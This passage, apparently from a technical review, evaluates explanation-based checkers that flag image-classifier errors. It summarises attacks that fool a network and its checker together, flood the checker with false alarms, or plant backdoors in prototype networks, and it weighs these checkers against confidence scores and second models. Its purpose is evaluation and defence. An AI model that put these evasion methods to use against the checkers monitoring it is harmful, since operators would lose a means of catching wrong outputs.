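| Compare concepts with labels for each photograph | at least one concept is wrong | 35 | unreliable detector |
| None of the above | the concepts are right | 20 | missing concepts, or a bird unlike its class profile |

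The order of the tests affects the counts, since one flag can fail several tests. Each row also needs a different fix. Averaging several checkers may remove the 30 flags caused by chance in training, but it would do little for the 20 flags in the last row, which need a better concept list.

Discarding flags that disappear on a rerun works as a filter only if false alarms are less stable than true ones. Suppose the rerun removes some false alarms but also removes the flag from 10 of the 40 photographs that the network got wrong. That leaves 30 true alarms and 85 false ones among the clear photographs. Precision falls from 27% to 26%, and the system loses a quarter of its true alarms. The operator therefore has to test stability on both groups.

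No amount of sorting flags will uncover the missed errors. For those, the reviewers need a random sample of unflagged photographs as well.

### Is a flag on a hard image really false?

Some false alarms may be worth checking anyway. A photograph can be so unclear that the network's correct answer is partly luck, and people found flagged images somewhat harder to classify in the study by Nanda and colleagues.

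The CUB labels give this view some support. Saralajew and colleagues found that class-level and per-image labels agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. One reason is that the relevant body part is often hidden or too small to see. If a species has grey legs but the photograph cuts them off, a mismatch on leg colour reflects missing evidence, even though the network named the bird correctly.

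But most of the causes above have little to do with how hard an image is for people. Human reviewers easily saw the yellow crown that the concept detectors missed. A checker that has too few concepts, or that has learned its own code, will raise false alarms even on clear photographs.

The checker's measured precision also depends on how the operator counts ambiguous photographs. In the example, it is 27% if the operator leaves them out and 45% if every one counts as a deserved flag. Someone who decides after the fact which false alarms were "hard" can make almost any checker look good. It is safer to report the ambiguous group separately, and to show reviewers the false alarms mixed with unflagged photographs that the network also got right. If reviewers disagree no more often on the false alarms than on the unflagged photographs, the checker is not finding hard images.

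Even an ambiguous image is worth sending to a person only if that person can settle the question. If the legs are outside the frame, a second opinion won't help, and the operator needs another photograph.

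## Can an attacker make both classifiers agree on the wrong answer?

An attacker who knows of the checker needs a shared error. If x is the original image, y its correct label and t the wrong one, the altered image x̃ must satisfy

f(x̃) = t, g(x̃) = t and ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε, with t ≠ y.

Here f is the network, g is the checker, and ε is the largest change the attacker is allowed to make. If the checker gives a verdict instead of a label, the attacker must get it to accept the explanation as consistent with t.

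Requiring g to give the same wrong label can only reduce the number of images that work for the attacker. The check protects x if no nearby image gets the same wrong label from both models. With ten classes, an untargeted attacker can try nine wrong labels, while a targeted attacker has only one.

Attackers usually search for such an image by minimising a sum, ℓ_f + λℓ_g, in which each term measures how far one model is from the attacker's goal and λ sets the balance between them. The search is hard when changes that reduce one term increase the other. Defenders hope this is usually the case, so that only a visible change can fool both models. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive attack by Nanda and colleagues needed changes about 17 times as large as those needed to attack the label alone, which supports this hope. However, tests with attribution maps do not support it.

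### Choosing the label and the map separately

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, attacked two ImageNet networks together with their explanations. The attacker had full access to both, aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label, and tried to keep the map close to that of the original image. They tested four kinds of map:

- The plain gradient map.
- CAM (class activation mapping), which shows where the features in the network's last convolutional layer support the class.
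- MASK, which searches for a small region whose replacement with noise lowers the predicted probability.
- RTS, in which a separately trained network predicts the map.

| Map | Labels changed, ResNet-50 | Labels changed, DenseNet-169 | Change in map, ordinary PGD | Change in map, joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 100% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| CAM | 100% | 100% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| MASK | 98% | 96% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
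| RTS | 100% | 100% | 0.22 | 0.01 |

The last two columns give the average difference per pixel from the original map for ResNet-50, on a scale from 0 to 1. The success rates count only changed labels, so the table does not show how often the attacker achieved both goals. But judging by the averages, the joint attack almost certainly kept the maps much closer to the originals than PGD did in most cases.

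These images would fool a person who looks at the map for signs of tampering, but not necessarily a checker, because a peacock's map doesn't match the label "owl". To fool the checker, the attacker has to make the image produce an owl's map.

In an experiment that comes closer to this, Zhang and colleagues chose a wrong label at random and again took the target map from a photograph of a different class. The attack produced the chosen label every time, with maps very similar to the target. It also worked when the target was a random patch. The CAM maps then differed from the target by 0.04 and from the original map by 0.50. The gradient maps were harder to control, differing from the target by 0.10 and from the original by 0.16.

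If an attacker can pair a label with the map of an unrelated class, pairing "owl" with an owl's map should be no harder. Zhang and colleagues did not test a classifier trained on maps, which might detect the remaining differences between forged and genuine maps. But an attacker who knew about that classifier could include its output in the attack's objective.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the attack works because each explanation describes only part of the network's behaviour, so an attacker has to make only that part look normal. CAM uses the network's late features but ignores how the output responds to changes in the input, and MASK does the reverse.

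The attacks' effects on other kinds of map support this. Images designed to preserve the CAM map changed the gradient map almost as much as ordinary PGD did (0.09 compared with 0.10). Images designed to preserve the MASK map changed the RTS map by 0.74, more than three times as much as PGD. This is a reason to use several kinds of map, as Vardhan and colleagues did, although an attacker could try to control all of them at once.

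In one such test, adding a defense that the attacker also had to evade did not protect the system. A version of feature squeezing that smooths the image detected about 99% of the joint attacks on MASK and RTS. When the attacker also took the smoothing into account, detection fell to 16.5% for MASK and 3.4% for RTS. The maps remained about as close to the originals as before.

### When do the two goals conflict?

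Zhang and colleagues prove that the goals must conflict to some extent if the map accounts for the whole change in the output. They use a version of integrated gradients that starts from the original image instead of a blank one. The score Δmᵢ is then pixel i's share of the rise in the wrong class's probability, p, and the shares add up to the total:

p(x̃) − p(x) = Σ Δmᵢ ≤ Σ |Δmᵢ|

Raising the probability from 0.05 to 0.95 therefore requires scores whose sizes add up to at least 0.90. But an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so the average score could be as small as 0.000006. The result rules out an unchanged map, but it allows changes that a checker would barely detect. In practice, a checker also doesn't have the original image to compare with.

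How strict the checker is probably matters more. In *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026) attacked a small CIFAR-10 network and its Grad-CAM map together, aiming for a wrong label and a map that showed a plain square. Without changing any pixel value by more than 8/255, they made the network mislabel practically every image, and 99.3% of the maps matched the square closely enough to pass a threshold based on seven people's judgments of sample maps.

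A change of 8/255 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image is an L2 distance of 1.74, about a third of the average that Nanda and colleagues needed on the same dataset. Their check required 45 outputs to match the wrong class. In the other study, the attacker only had to bring a Grad-CAM map, a coarse picture computed from the network's own late features, close to a target. The two studies also used different networks and search methods, which may explain part of the gap.

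### Attacks on interpretable models

A designer might avoid maps and use an interpretable model as the checker. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) tested prototype networks, which classify an image by how similar its parts are to stored patches from training images. Such a network is meant to recognize a bird, for example, because its wing looks like a wing in a stored patch.

In three versions of ProtoViT, a prototype network for recognising bird species, researchers replaced the bird patches with patches from photographs of cars and then retrained the last layer. Accuracy fell from 87.2% to 85.7%, from 86.1% to 83.6% and from 84.5% to 77.8%. One version recognised a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye resembled a headlight. Such a model could still catch errors as a checker, because its labels are mostly right, but the reasons it gives the operator would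 be worthless.

Baniecki and Biecek also planted backdoors in PIP-Net, a prototype network that they trained on skin lesions and bone X-rays. A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes the label when a small trigger appears in the image. In one version, the explanation stayed much the same, and the trigger changed 75% to 91% of labels. In another, the explanation showed misleading evidence for the new label, and the trigger changed 78% to 97%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most about six percentage points. Inspecting the model's prototypes does not reveal the backdoor, because none of the example images contains the trigger.

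This attacker has to alter the model or its training data, so the danger is greatest for an operator who downloads a checker or trains it on data from strangers. A backdoor in the network alone would cause disagreements that the checker could catch. If the attacker plants the same trigger in both the network and the checker, they will agree on the wrong label whenever the trigger appears.

Baniecki and Biecek expect concept bottleneck models to be safer because people can compare the named concepts with the picture, but they did not attack any. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, calculated how far a model's concept scores must move before its label changes. For a model with 312 concepts and 15 bird species, the average distance was 0.46, less than half the distance of switching one concept fully from absent to present. A small shift spread over several concepts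 was therefore enough to change the label.

Sridhar's defence trains the model to keep its concept scores further from the boundaries between classes. The recommended setting raised the distance to 14.3 and lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 70.2%. A stronger setting raised the distance to over 4,200 and lowered accuracy to 61.6%. The 4,200 figure is hard to interpret, because two lists of 312 scores between 0 and 1 can be at most 17.7 apart. These are also mainly distances between concept scores, whereas a real attacker changes pixels. Sridhar shows that a larger distance in concepts requires a larger change in pixels, but the size of that change depends on the sensitivity of the concept detectors, which the paper does not measure.

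Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, studied this dependence on the detectors. A neural probabilistic circuit first estimates attributes such as colour and shape, then combines them with a learned model of which attributes go with which class:

P(y | x) = Σₐ P(y | a) · Πₖ P(aₖ | x)

The sum is over all combinations of attributes, a. Chen and Zhao prove that the attack can change the class probabilities by at most the sum of its changes to the individual attribute probabilities. The second stage therefore cannot amplify the attack, and the model's robustness depends on the attribute detectors.

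Their improved version, RNPC, tolerates some wrong attributes. If any two classes differ in at least d attributes, it assigns a combination to a class when no more than

r = ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋

attributes are wrong. With d = 5, it can tolerate two. In one test, the models had to add up five handwritten digits, and the attacker targeted one digit, changing each pixel value by up to 0.11. The accuracy of the original version fell below 40%, while RNPC stayed above 80%. Both were over 99% accurate on unaltered images.

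The advantage shrank on traffic signs. The detectors had apparently learned to associate attributes that occur together, such as a diamond shape and the colour white, so an attack on one attribute also damaged others. Chen and Zhao selected their data so that the classes differed in enough attributes, and their attacker tried to make attributes wrong without targeting a particular class. Someone trying to match the network's wrong label would choose the attributes more carefully, so the 80% may overstate the protection in a checker.

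Tolerating errors should reduce false alarms, but it could also help this attacker. Suppose two classes differ in five attributes. A checker that requires a perfect match accepts the wrong class only if the attacker changes all five, while RNPC would assign the image to the wrong class after three changes.

### Forcing false alarms

An attacker can also leave the prediction right and change the explanation. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes an attack that does this to two ImageNet networks using only their predictions and explanations. The table shows one mild setting for DeepLIFT SHAP, an approximate version of SHAP. The change in the explanation map is the total absolute difference divided by the total of the original map, so it can exceed 100%.

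| Network | Map change, attack | Map change, random noise | Confidence change, attack | Confidence change, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 52.8% | 49.9% | 2.3 points | 0.9 points |
| ViT-B16 | 109.3% | 56.3% | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |

The attack was much more effective than noise on ViT-B16, a vision transformer, but barely better on ResNet-18. The noise results suggest that maps can change a great deal even without an attacker.

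Pesce and colleagues did not run a checker on these images, so the number of false alarms they would cause is unknown. A checker that expects a typical map for the predicted class could plausibly flag many of them. Suppose a system processes 100,000 inputs a day and raises 50 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. If an attacker submits another 2,000 images with altered maps and the checker flags 90% of them, that adds 1,800 false alarms and lowers precision from 4.8% to 1.8%. The operator may then relax the threshold or stop reading the flags, as Axelsson feared for intrusion detection, and either response would make a real attack easier.

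### Training against attacks on explanations

Adversarial training is the standard way to protect a network's labels from attack. Developers attack their own network during training and teach it to label the altered images correctly. Hahnemann and colleagues tested whether this also protects Grad-CAM maps. They compared three standard versions of adversarial training, which ignore explanations, with six methods designed to stabilise explanations.

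Against the standard versions, an attack that tried to turn the map into a square while keeping the label correct succeeded on none of the images. Five of the six specialised methods failed to prevent it. Hahnemann and colleagues do not know why ordinary training works so well. They had trouble finding good settings for several of the specialised methods, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to those methods.

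This protection against forced false alarms lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The original networks were at least 91.6% accurate, and the three standard versions reduced this to between 75% and 80%. On 10,000 ordinary images, the network would make at least 2,000 errors instead of about 840. The checker would have to catch most of the additional errors to offset this loss.

Hahnemann and colleagues trained networks to resist attacks that change the label but preserve the map. Under such an attack, these networks still labelled only 32% to 38% of images correctly, and the maps changed very little. A stable map helps a checker only if it clearly differs from the usual maps of the wrong class. The study measured distances between maps but did not test a checker, so it does not show how often maps differ enough to help.

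Its results also come from one small type of network, one image dataset and one kind of map. Repeating the experiments would take about 16,320 hours on high-end graphics processors, which partly explains the narrow scope. However, the defences did transfer between attack goals. Networks trained against attacks that aimed for maps highlighting the left half of the image also resisted attacks that aimed for the right half.

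### A guarantee for a few altered features

Experiments can only show that particular attacks failed, but *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee for one type of classifier, the random subspace method. This method randomly picks k of an input's d features (words, if the input is text), hides the rest, and uses an ordinary classifier to label the input. It repeats this many times and takes a majority vote.

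The importance of feature i for the winning label ŷ is

αᵢ = (1/d) · P(the group votes for ŷ | the group contains i).

The guarantee applies to an attacker who changes the winning label by altering a few features while trying to keep them out of the explanation. Those features should still be among the explanation's highest ranked.

For example, suppose a text has 100 words, each group contains 10, and the attacker replaces one word. That word is in 10% of the groups, and the other groups vote as before. If the wrong label's share of the vote rises from 45% to 54%, the nine additional points must come from the groups with the new word. At least 90% of those groups must then vote for the wrong label, which gives the new word an importance of at least 0.009. The importance scores of all 100 words add up to the label's 54% share of the vote, so their average is 0.0054. The attacker cannot change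 the result without giving the new word above-average importance.

The argument depends on the attacker leaving most features unchanged. FGSM and PGD usually change every pixel slightly, so every group contains altered features and any vote could change. The guarantee also covers only the voting classifier, so an operator with an ordinary network would have to replace it or run it on many partly hidden copies of each input. Such systems can need more than 1,000 runs per input, although Wang and Jia's explanation reuses the votes and adds only about 0.03 seconds.

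Finding the altered features is also not enough to detect an attack, because every prediction has top-ranked features, including correct predictions on unaltered inputs. A person or a checker still has to decide whether those features look suspicious, and the guarantee does not limit how often that decision is wrong.

### What should a test of a checker report?

A test should start with a threat model that includes the attacker's goal and whether the attacker can tamper with the models. An attacker who wants both classifiers to agree on a wrong answer needs a different objective from one who wants to cause false alarms, and resistance to one attack is weak evidence of resistance to the other.

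The attack should be designed for the checker and tuned separately for each defended system. Carlini's result on AmI shows that a high detection rate can mean little when nobody has tried to get past the checker. Even an attack that targets both models can be too weak. Hahnemann and colleagues' first objective produced the square map on only 23% of images, while a better one produced it on 99%, although the networks were undefended in both cases. They also found that the attack changed the label long before it changed the map. A test that stops as soon as the label changes would therefore make the explanation look more secure than it is.

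The tester should choose the flagging threshold on unaltered images, keep it fixed for every attack, and report the false-alarm rate at that threshold.

Evaluations also need to report the share of all attempts that end in an unflagged error alongside the detection rate. Suppose an attack on 1,000 images changes 950 labels and the checker flags 700 of those. The detection rate is 74%, and 250 attempts succeed. A more careful attack might change only 400 labels, of which the checker flags 100. The detection rate falls to 25%, about a third of what it was, but the number of successful attempts rises only from 250 to 300.

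## Does an explanation-based checker beat a confidence score or an ordinary second model?

A checker takes effort to build and adds computation for every input, so it needs to catch errors that simpler methods miss. The simplest alternative is the network's highest probability, which the network already computes. Other detectors use the rest of the probabilities, the network's internal activations, or an ordinary second model.

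*DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) shows that the best possible detector flags an input x whenever Pe(x), the probability that the network's label for x is wrong, exceeds a threshold. An attribution map computed from x and the network cannot improve on this rule, because it contains no information that x and the network lack. But nobody knows Pe(x), and an explanation might make it easier to estimate. A checker built on a model such as CLIP also adds information from other training data, though an ordinary second model can do the same.

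### The network's own probabilities

The simplest estimate of Pe(x) is one minus the highest probability. The main version of DOCTOR uses all the probabilities:

s(x) = 1 − Σ p_c²

The score is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the network's probabilities would differ. Suppose the network gives "owl" a probability of 0.6. If the other 0.4 all goes to "heron", the score is 0.48. If it is spread evenly over eight classes, the score is 0.62, although the highest probability is still 0.6. With only two classes, this score and the highest probability rank images in the same order of uncertainty.

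Granese and colleagues report false-alarm rates up to 4% lower than competing methods when they also alter the input slightly using the network's gradients. Both scores still depend on the network's probabilities being roughly right, so an attack that makes the network confident in a wrong label makes both scores low.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared confidence scores from several research fields on six image datasets. Its measure, AURC (the area under the risk–coverage curve), is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all thresholds. Unlike AUROC, AURC also improves when a method makes the network itself more accurate.

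The table shows some of the results for convolutional networks, with AURC in percent, where lower is better. "Dropout average" runs the network 50 times with random neurons switched off and averages the probabilities. ConfidNet is a small extra network trained to predict the probability of the correct class.

| Score | Wildlife cameras | Tissue images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
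|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 6.2 | 1.0 | 0.56 | 7.0 | 28.9 |
| Highest probability, dropout average | 5.3 | 0.7 | 0.52 | 6.7 | 26.9 |
| ConfidNet | 14.3 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 7.3 | 29.0 |

ConfidNet halved the figure for tissue images but more than doubled it for wildlife photographs. Across the whole study, no method consistently beat the probability scores, except on images from classes absent from the training data. The dropout average was often better than a single run but needs 50 times the computation.

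Jaeger and colleagues' study shows that a win on one or two datasets is weak evidence, but it doesn't show that explanation-based checkers fail, because it didn't test them. The comparisons in earlier sections are also uneven. The unnamed concepts of Nanda and colleagues tied with confidence scores on ordinary errors, DECIDER clearly beat them on three biased datasets but barely on CIFAR-100, and ORCA's gains on ordinary photographs were small.

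Results from 2025 and 2026 are also inconclusive. On unaltered images, the classifier's highest class probability performed better than Kalita and Singh's stability score but worse than ViLU, which needs labelled examples of errors that an operator may not have.

Rounding can also distort these comparisons. A very confident network gives many images a top probability so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1, so those images can no longer be ranked by confidence. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues measured an AUROC of 94.9% for the highest probability at 64-bit precision, but 85.9% at the usual 32 bits. A checker compared with the 32-bit score could therefore appear nine points better solely because of rounding.

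### Internal activations

A detector can also use the network's activations directly, for example by measuring how far an image's activations are from those typical of the training classes. In the study by Jaeger and colleagues, this distance did worse than the network's highest class probability for a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, with an AURC of 2.1% compared with 1.4% (lower is better). It did better when the test included house-number digits, which the network had never been trained on, with 12.4% compared with 14.7%.

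Activations may be more useful against attacks. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) observe that attacks often cause large changes concentrated in a few consecutive layers. Their detector checks for this pattern and measures how much the network's output changes when the image is slightly modified. They report strong detection of standard attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with much less computation than detectors that need an external model or a stored set of reference images.

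This matters for detectors that apply SHAP to a hidden layer, because SHAP values are computed from activations. For the detector in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, a natural control would be the same classifier trained on the 64 raw activations instead of the 640 SHAP values. If that classifier did equally well, SHAP would add nothing to detection.

### A second run of the same network

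The simplest second model is the same network trained again. If both runs have the same error rate, e, the share of inputs they disagree on can be anywhere from 0 to 2e. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that it was usually close to e.

In one experiment with networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, those that differed only in their random starting weights had an average error rate of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of test images. Those trained on separate sets of images had an error rate of 34.1% and disagreed on 35.4%. An operator could therefore estimate the error rate by counting disagreements, without any correct labels.

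Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal on average if the runs are calibrated as a group. The runs are calibrated in this sense if, among images where a share q of them vote for a class, that class is correct for a share q of the images.

But a good estimate of the average does not identify the wrong predictions. Suppose that for each of 100 photographs, 90% of runs vote "owl" and 10% vote "heron". If the runs are calibrated, 90 of the photographs show owls and 10 show herons. A random run is wrong 10% of the time on the owls and 90% of the time on the herons, so its average error rate is

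0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%.

Two random runs also disagree 18% of the time, but they disagree equally often on every photograph. Their disagreement rate therefore gives the right average but doesn't help identify which ten photographs are herons.

The formulas for J (the share of inputs that both models get wrong) and S (the share on which they give the same wrong label) show what a single pair can achieve. If both models have error rate e and disagree on a share e of the inputs, then

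2e − J − S = e, so J + S = e.

S cannot be larger than J, so S is at most e/2. The pair therefore detects at least half of the first network's errors, and at least half of its flags are correct. With two classes, both figures are exactly half, so if the network makes 1,000 errors on 10,000 images, the pair raises 1,000 flags, of which 500 are correct.

This sets a useful minimum for explanation-based checkers. On CIFAR-10, Nanda and colleagues' concept check caught about 43% of ordinary errors with a precision of 52%. If the equality held for their network, a second training run would reach at least 50% on both measures, but it would double the computation, whereas a concept layer adds little.

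This equality is not guaranteed. Kirsch and Gal (2022) point out in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, which is when an operator most needs the estimate. Checking calibration on new data also requires labels, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. The result also concerns repeated runs of one training method. The disagreement rate need not match either model's error rate for other pairs, such as the similarly accurate classifiers in the study by Renard and colleagues, which disagreed on 11% to 29% of inputs.

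### A different kind of second model

An ordinary second model is a poor defence against attacks, because an altered image that fools one network often fools a similar one. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) already mentions detectors that compare several models in the hope that an attack will not fool them all.

Han, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples*, studied which second models help detect adversarial examples. When they attacked a convolutional network, another ordinary convolutional network also gave the false label a high probability, but a vision transformer, CLIP and an adversarially trained convolutional network gave it a low probability.

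Their detector, PID, uses the vision transformer and no explanation. If y is the network's label and g_y(x) is the second model's probability for that label, the score is

I(x) = 1 − g_y(x).

An input with a high score is flagged. Han and colleagues tested PID on ten attack settings, including PGD, C&W and DeepFool, as well as attacks that only query the network and attacks transferred from a similar network. They compared it with feature squeezing and with DiffPure, which removes noise from the image and looks for a changed prediction. They also compared it with SID, which uses a second classifier with differently shaped class boundaries, and EPS-AD, which uses an image-generating model to measure how unusual an input is. The table gives average AUROC in percent, except in the last row.

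| Detector | CIFAR-10, ordinary network | CIFAR-10, hardened network | ImageNet, ordinary network | ImageNet, hardened network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 99.3 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 96.8 |
| DiffPure | 94.6 | 71.3 | 92.8 | 67.4 |
| Feature squeezing | 82.4 | 63.8 | 76.1 | 67.3 |
| SID | 82.1 | 73.8 | not tested | not tested |
| EPS-AD | not tested | not tested | 85.8 | 91.5 |
| PID, PGD attack on both models | 58.1 | 87.2 | 79.3 | 86.0 |

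On CIFAR-10 with an ordinary network, PID's AUROC was at least 99% for C&W and DeepFool. Wang and colleagues' detector, which combined four kinds of attribution map, scored 98% on similar attacks. We can't use these figures to rank the two detectors because the networks and settings differ, but they suggest that an explanation is unnecessary against an attacker who ignores the checker. *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map* (2020) reports that a map-based detector performed at least as well as a leading rival. This would show that the map itself helps only if the rival were a second model of similar quality.

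PID did much worse against an informed attacker. When Han and colleagues attacked both models with PGD, changing each pixel value by up to 8/255, its AUROC for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell from 98.5% to 58.1%. Nanda and colleagues' concept check looks stronger, since fooling it took average changes about three times as large as this limit allows. However, the tests used different networks and attack methods.

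The second model's accuracy complicates the result. On CIFAR-10, the vision transformer was 98.4% accurate, compared with 92.2% for the ordinary network and 74.2% for the hardened one. An operator would get more accurate labels for unaltered images by using the transformer instead of either network. Han and colleagues attacked only images that the network had labelled correctly, so they did not test how well PID detects ordinary errors.

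PID also worked against attacks when its second model was a hardened convolutional network that was only 83.4% accurate, with an average AUROC of 95.1% for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The second model's high accuracy therefore cannot be the only reason PID works.

### An interpretable detector that ignores the label

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that is easy to interpret but does not check the network's answer. The detector computes 51 statistics from the image and passes them to a small classifier with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters. Thirty-nine describe how brightness changes from pixel to pixel, nine describe fine and coarse patterns, two describe edges and texture, and one measures how much the image differs from normal images.

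The detector was 97.8% to 99.75% accurate on the kinds of attack it had trained on, which included FGSM, PGD and C&W, and 86.2% to 99.6% accurate on other kinds. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, even a detector that was 99.75% accurate on both clean and attacked images would raise many false alarms, and only about 29% of the images it flagged would be attacks.

FeatureLens does not receive the network's label, so it cannot test whether that label is wrong. It gives a photograph of a heron the same result whether the network outputs "heron" or "stork". It would also flag an image from a failed attack, even though the network labelled it correctly. Its explanations describe features of the image, such as an unusual amount of fine detail, which could help someone investigate tampering but would not help a reviewer choose between two bird species.

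### Does the size of an explanation reveal errors?

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use explanations that come with a mathematical guarantee. Each one is a set of pixels, A, such that

f(x′) = f(x) whenever x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every pixel i in A and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every other pixel.

If the pixels in A stay fixed, no small change to the others can alter the label. The set is minimal, so removing any pixel from it breaks the guarantee. A large set suggests that the label is easy to change.

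For one network trained on MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, the average explanation contained 177 pixels when the label was right and 399 when it was wrong. For attacked digits, the averages were 466 when the label was right and 562 when it was wrong. A size threshold that caught most ordinary errors would probably also flag many correctly labelled attacked digits, because their explanations were larger on average.

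Wu and colleagues then compared explanation size with the highest probability on 500 correct and 500 wrong predictions each from MNIST and the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB. They describe size as "competitive". A simple classifier that used both measures was 82% accurate on 300 unseen MNIST predictions and 73% accurate on 300 from GTSRB, compared with about 50% for guessing.

These results do not show that size adds information about errors, because Wu and colleagues report no such classifier trained on confidence alone, which might also reach 82%. The test sets are small, so each figure has a margin of error of about four or five percentage points, too large to rule out a modest improvement.

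Explanation size was more useful for detecting unfamiliar images. When Wu and colleagues gave a digit classifier CIFAR-10 photographs and traffic signs, size had AUROCs of 93% and 98%, both higher than confidence. But these images are easy to tell from digits, and the explanations are slow to compute. Although all the networks were very small, the average time per image ranged from 28 seconds to about six minutes, even with the fastest combination of methods for each network.

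A similar guarantee can detect errors without producing an explanation. Franco (2024), in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, accepts a prediction only if the label provably stays the same within a small distance of the input. This test rejected about 75% of wrong predictions and 11% of correct ones. In Wu and colleagues' method, an image that passes such a test at distance ε has an empty explanation. Explanation size may therefore mostly measure how stable the label is, in which case the choice of pixels matters little for detection.

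### A reason that a reviewer can use

An explanation may help the person reviewing a flagged input even if it does not improve detection. An ordinary second model outputs only a different label, such as "stork" instead of "heron", while a concept checker can also show that it detected a red beak, which the reviewer can look for in the photograph.

Testing whether the checker's reasons help reviewers requires a separate comparison between reviewers who see the reasons and reviewers who do not. The online workers who labelled flagged images for Nanda and colleagues were not shown any concepts, so their accuracy is not evidence that reasons help.

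Such a test also has to count the correct predictions that reviewers change to wrong ones. Suppose reviewers receive 1,500 flagged predictions, of which 300 are wrong. Without reasons, they correct 240 errors and change 60 correct predictions to wrong ones, a net gain of 180. With reasons, they correct 270 errors, but misleading concepts lead them to change 150 correct predictions, so the net gain is only 120.

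A reason is most useful when the reviewer can check it against the image. Time per case also matters, because a reviewer who decides twice as fast can handle twice as many flags.

### A fair comparison

A researcher could test what interpretability contributes by building two checkers that are otherwise nearly identical. Both would start from the same pretrained model and use the same images, augmentation and amount of computation. One would have to pass its information through a layer of named concepts, while the other would use a layer of the same size without named concepts. The researcher would train each several times and adjust the more accurate one until their accuracies matched.

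Suppose both checkers mislabel 1,500 of 10,000 images, including 300 of the network's 500 errors. The ordinary checker gives the network's wrong label on 200 of those 300 images, while the concept checker does so on only 100. Both raise 1,200 false alarms, but the concept checker raises 400 true alarms and the ordinary one 300. Catching those 100 additional errors would be evidence that concepts improve detection. If both checkers caught the same number, the only question left to test would be whether concepts help reviewers.

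The comparison should cover ordinary errors, distribution shift and attacks designed separately for each checker. It should also include the network's confidence. A researcher could train one model to predict errors from confidence alone and another from confidence plus the checker's score, then compare them on new images. Only if the second model predicted errors better than the first would the test show that the checker adds information beyond confidence.

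In the test with reviewers, the researcher would use images that both checkers flag. One group would see only the alternative label, a second would also see the detected concepts, and a third would see plausible concepts from a different image. If the third group did as well as the second, the reviewers would be benefiting from being given a reason, whether or not it was true.
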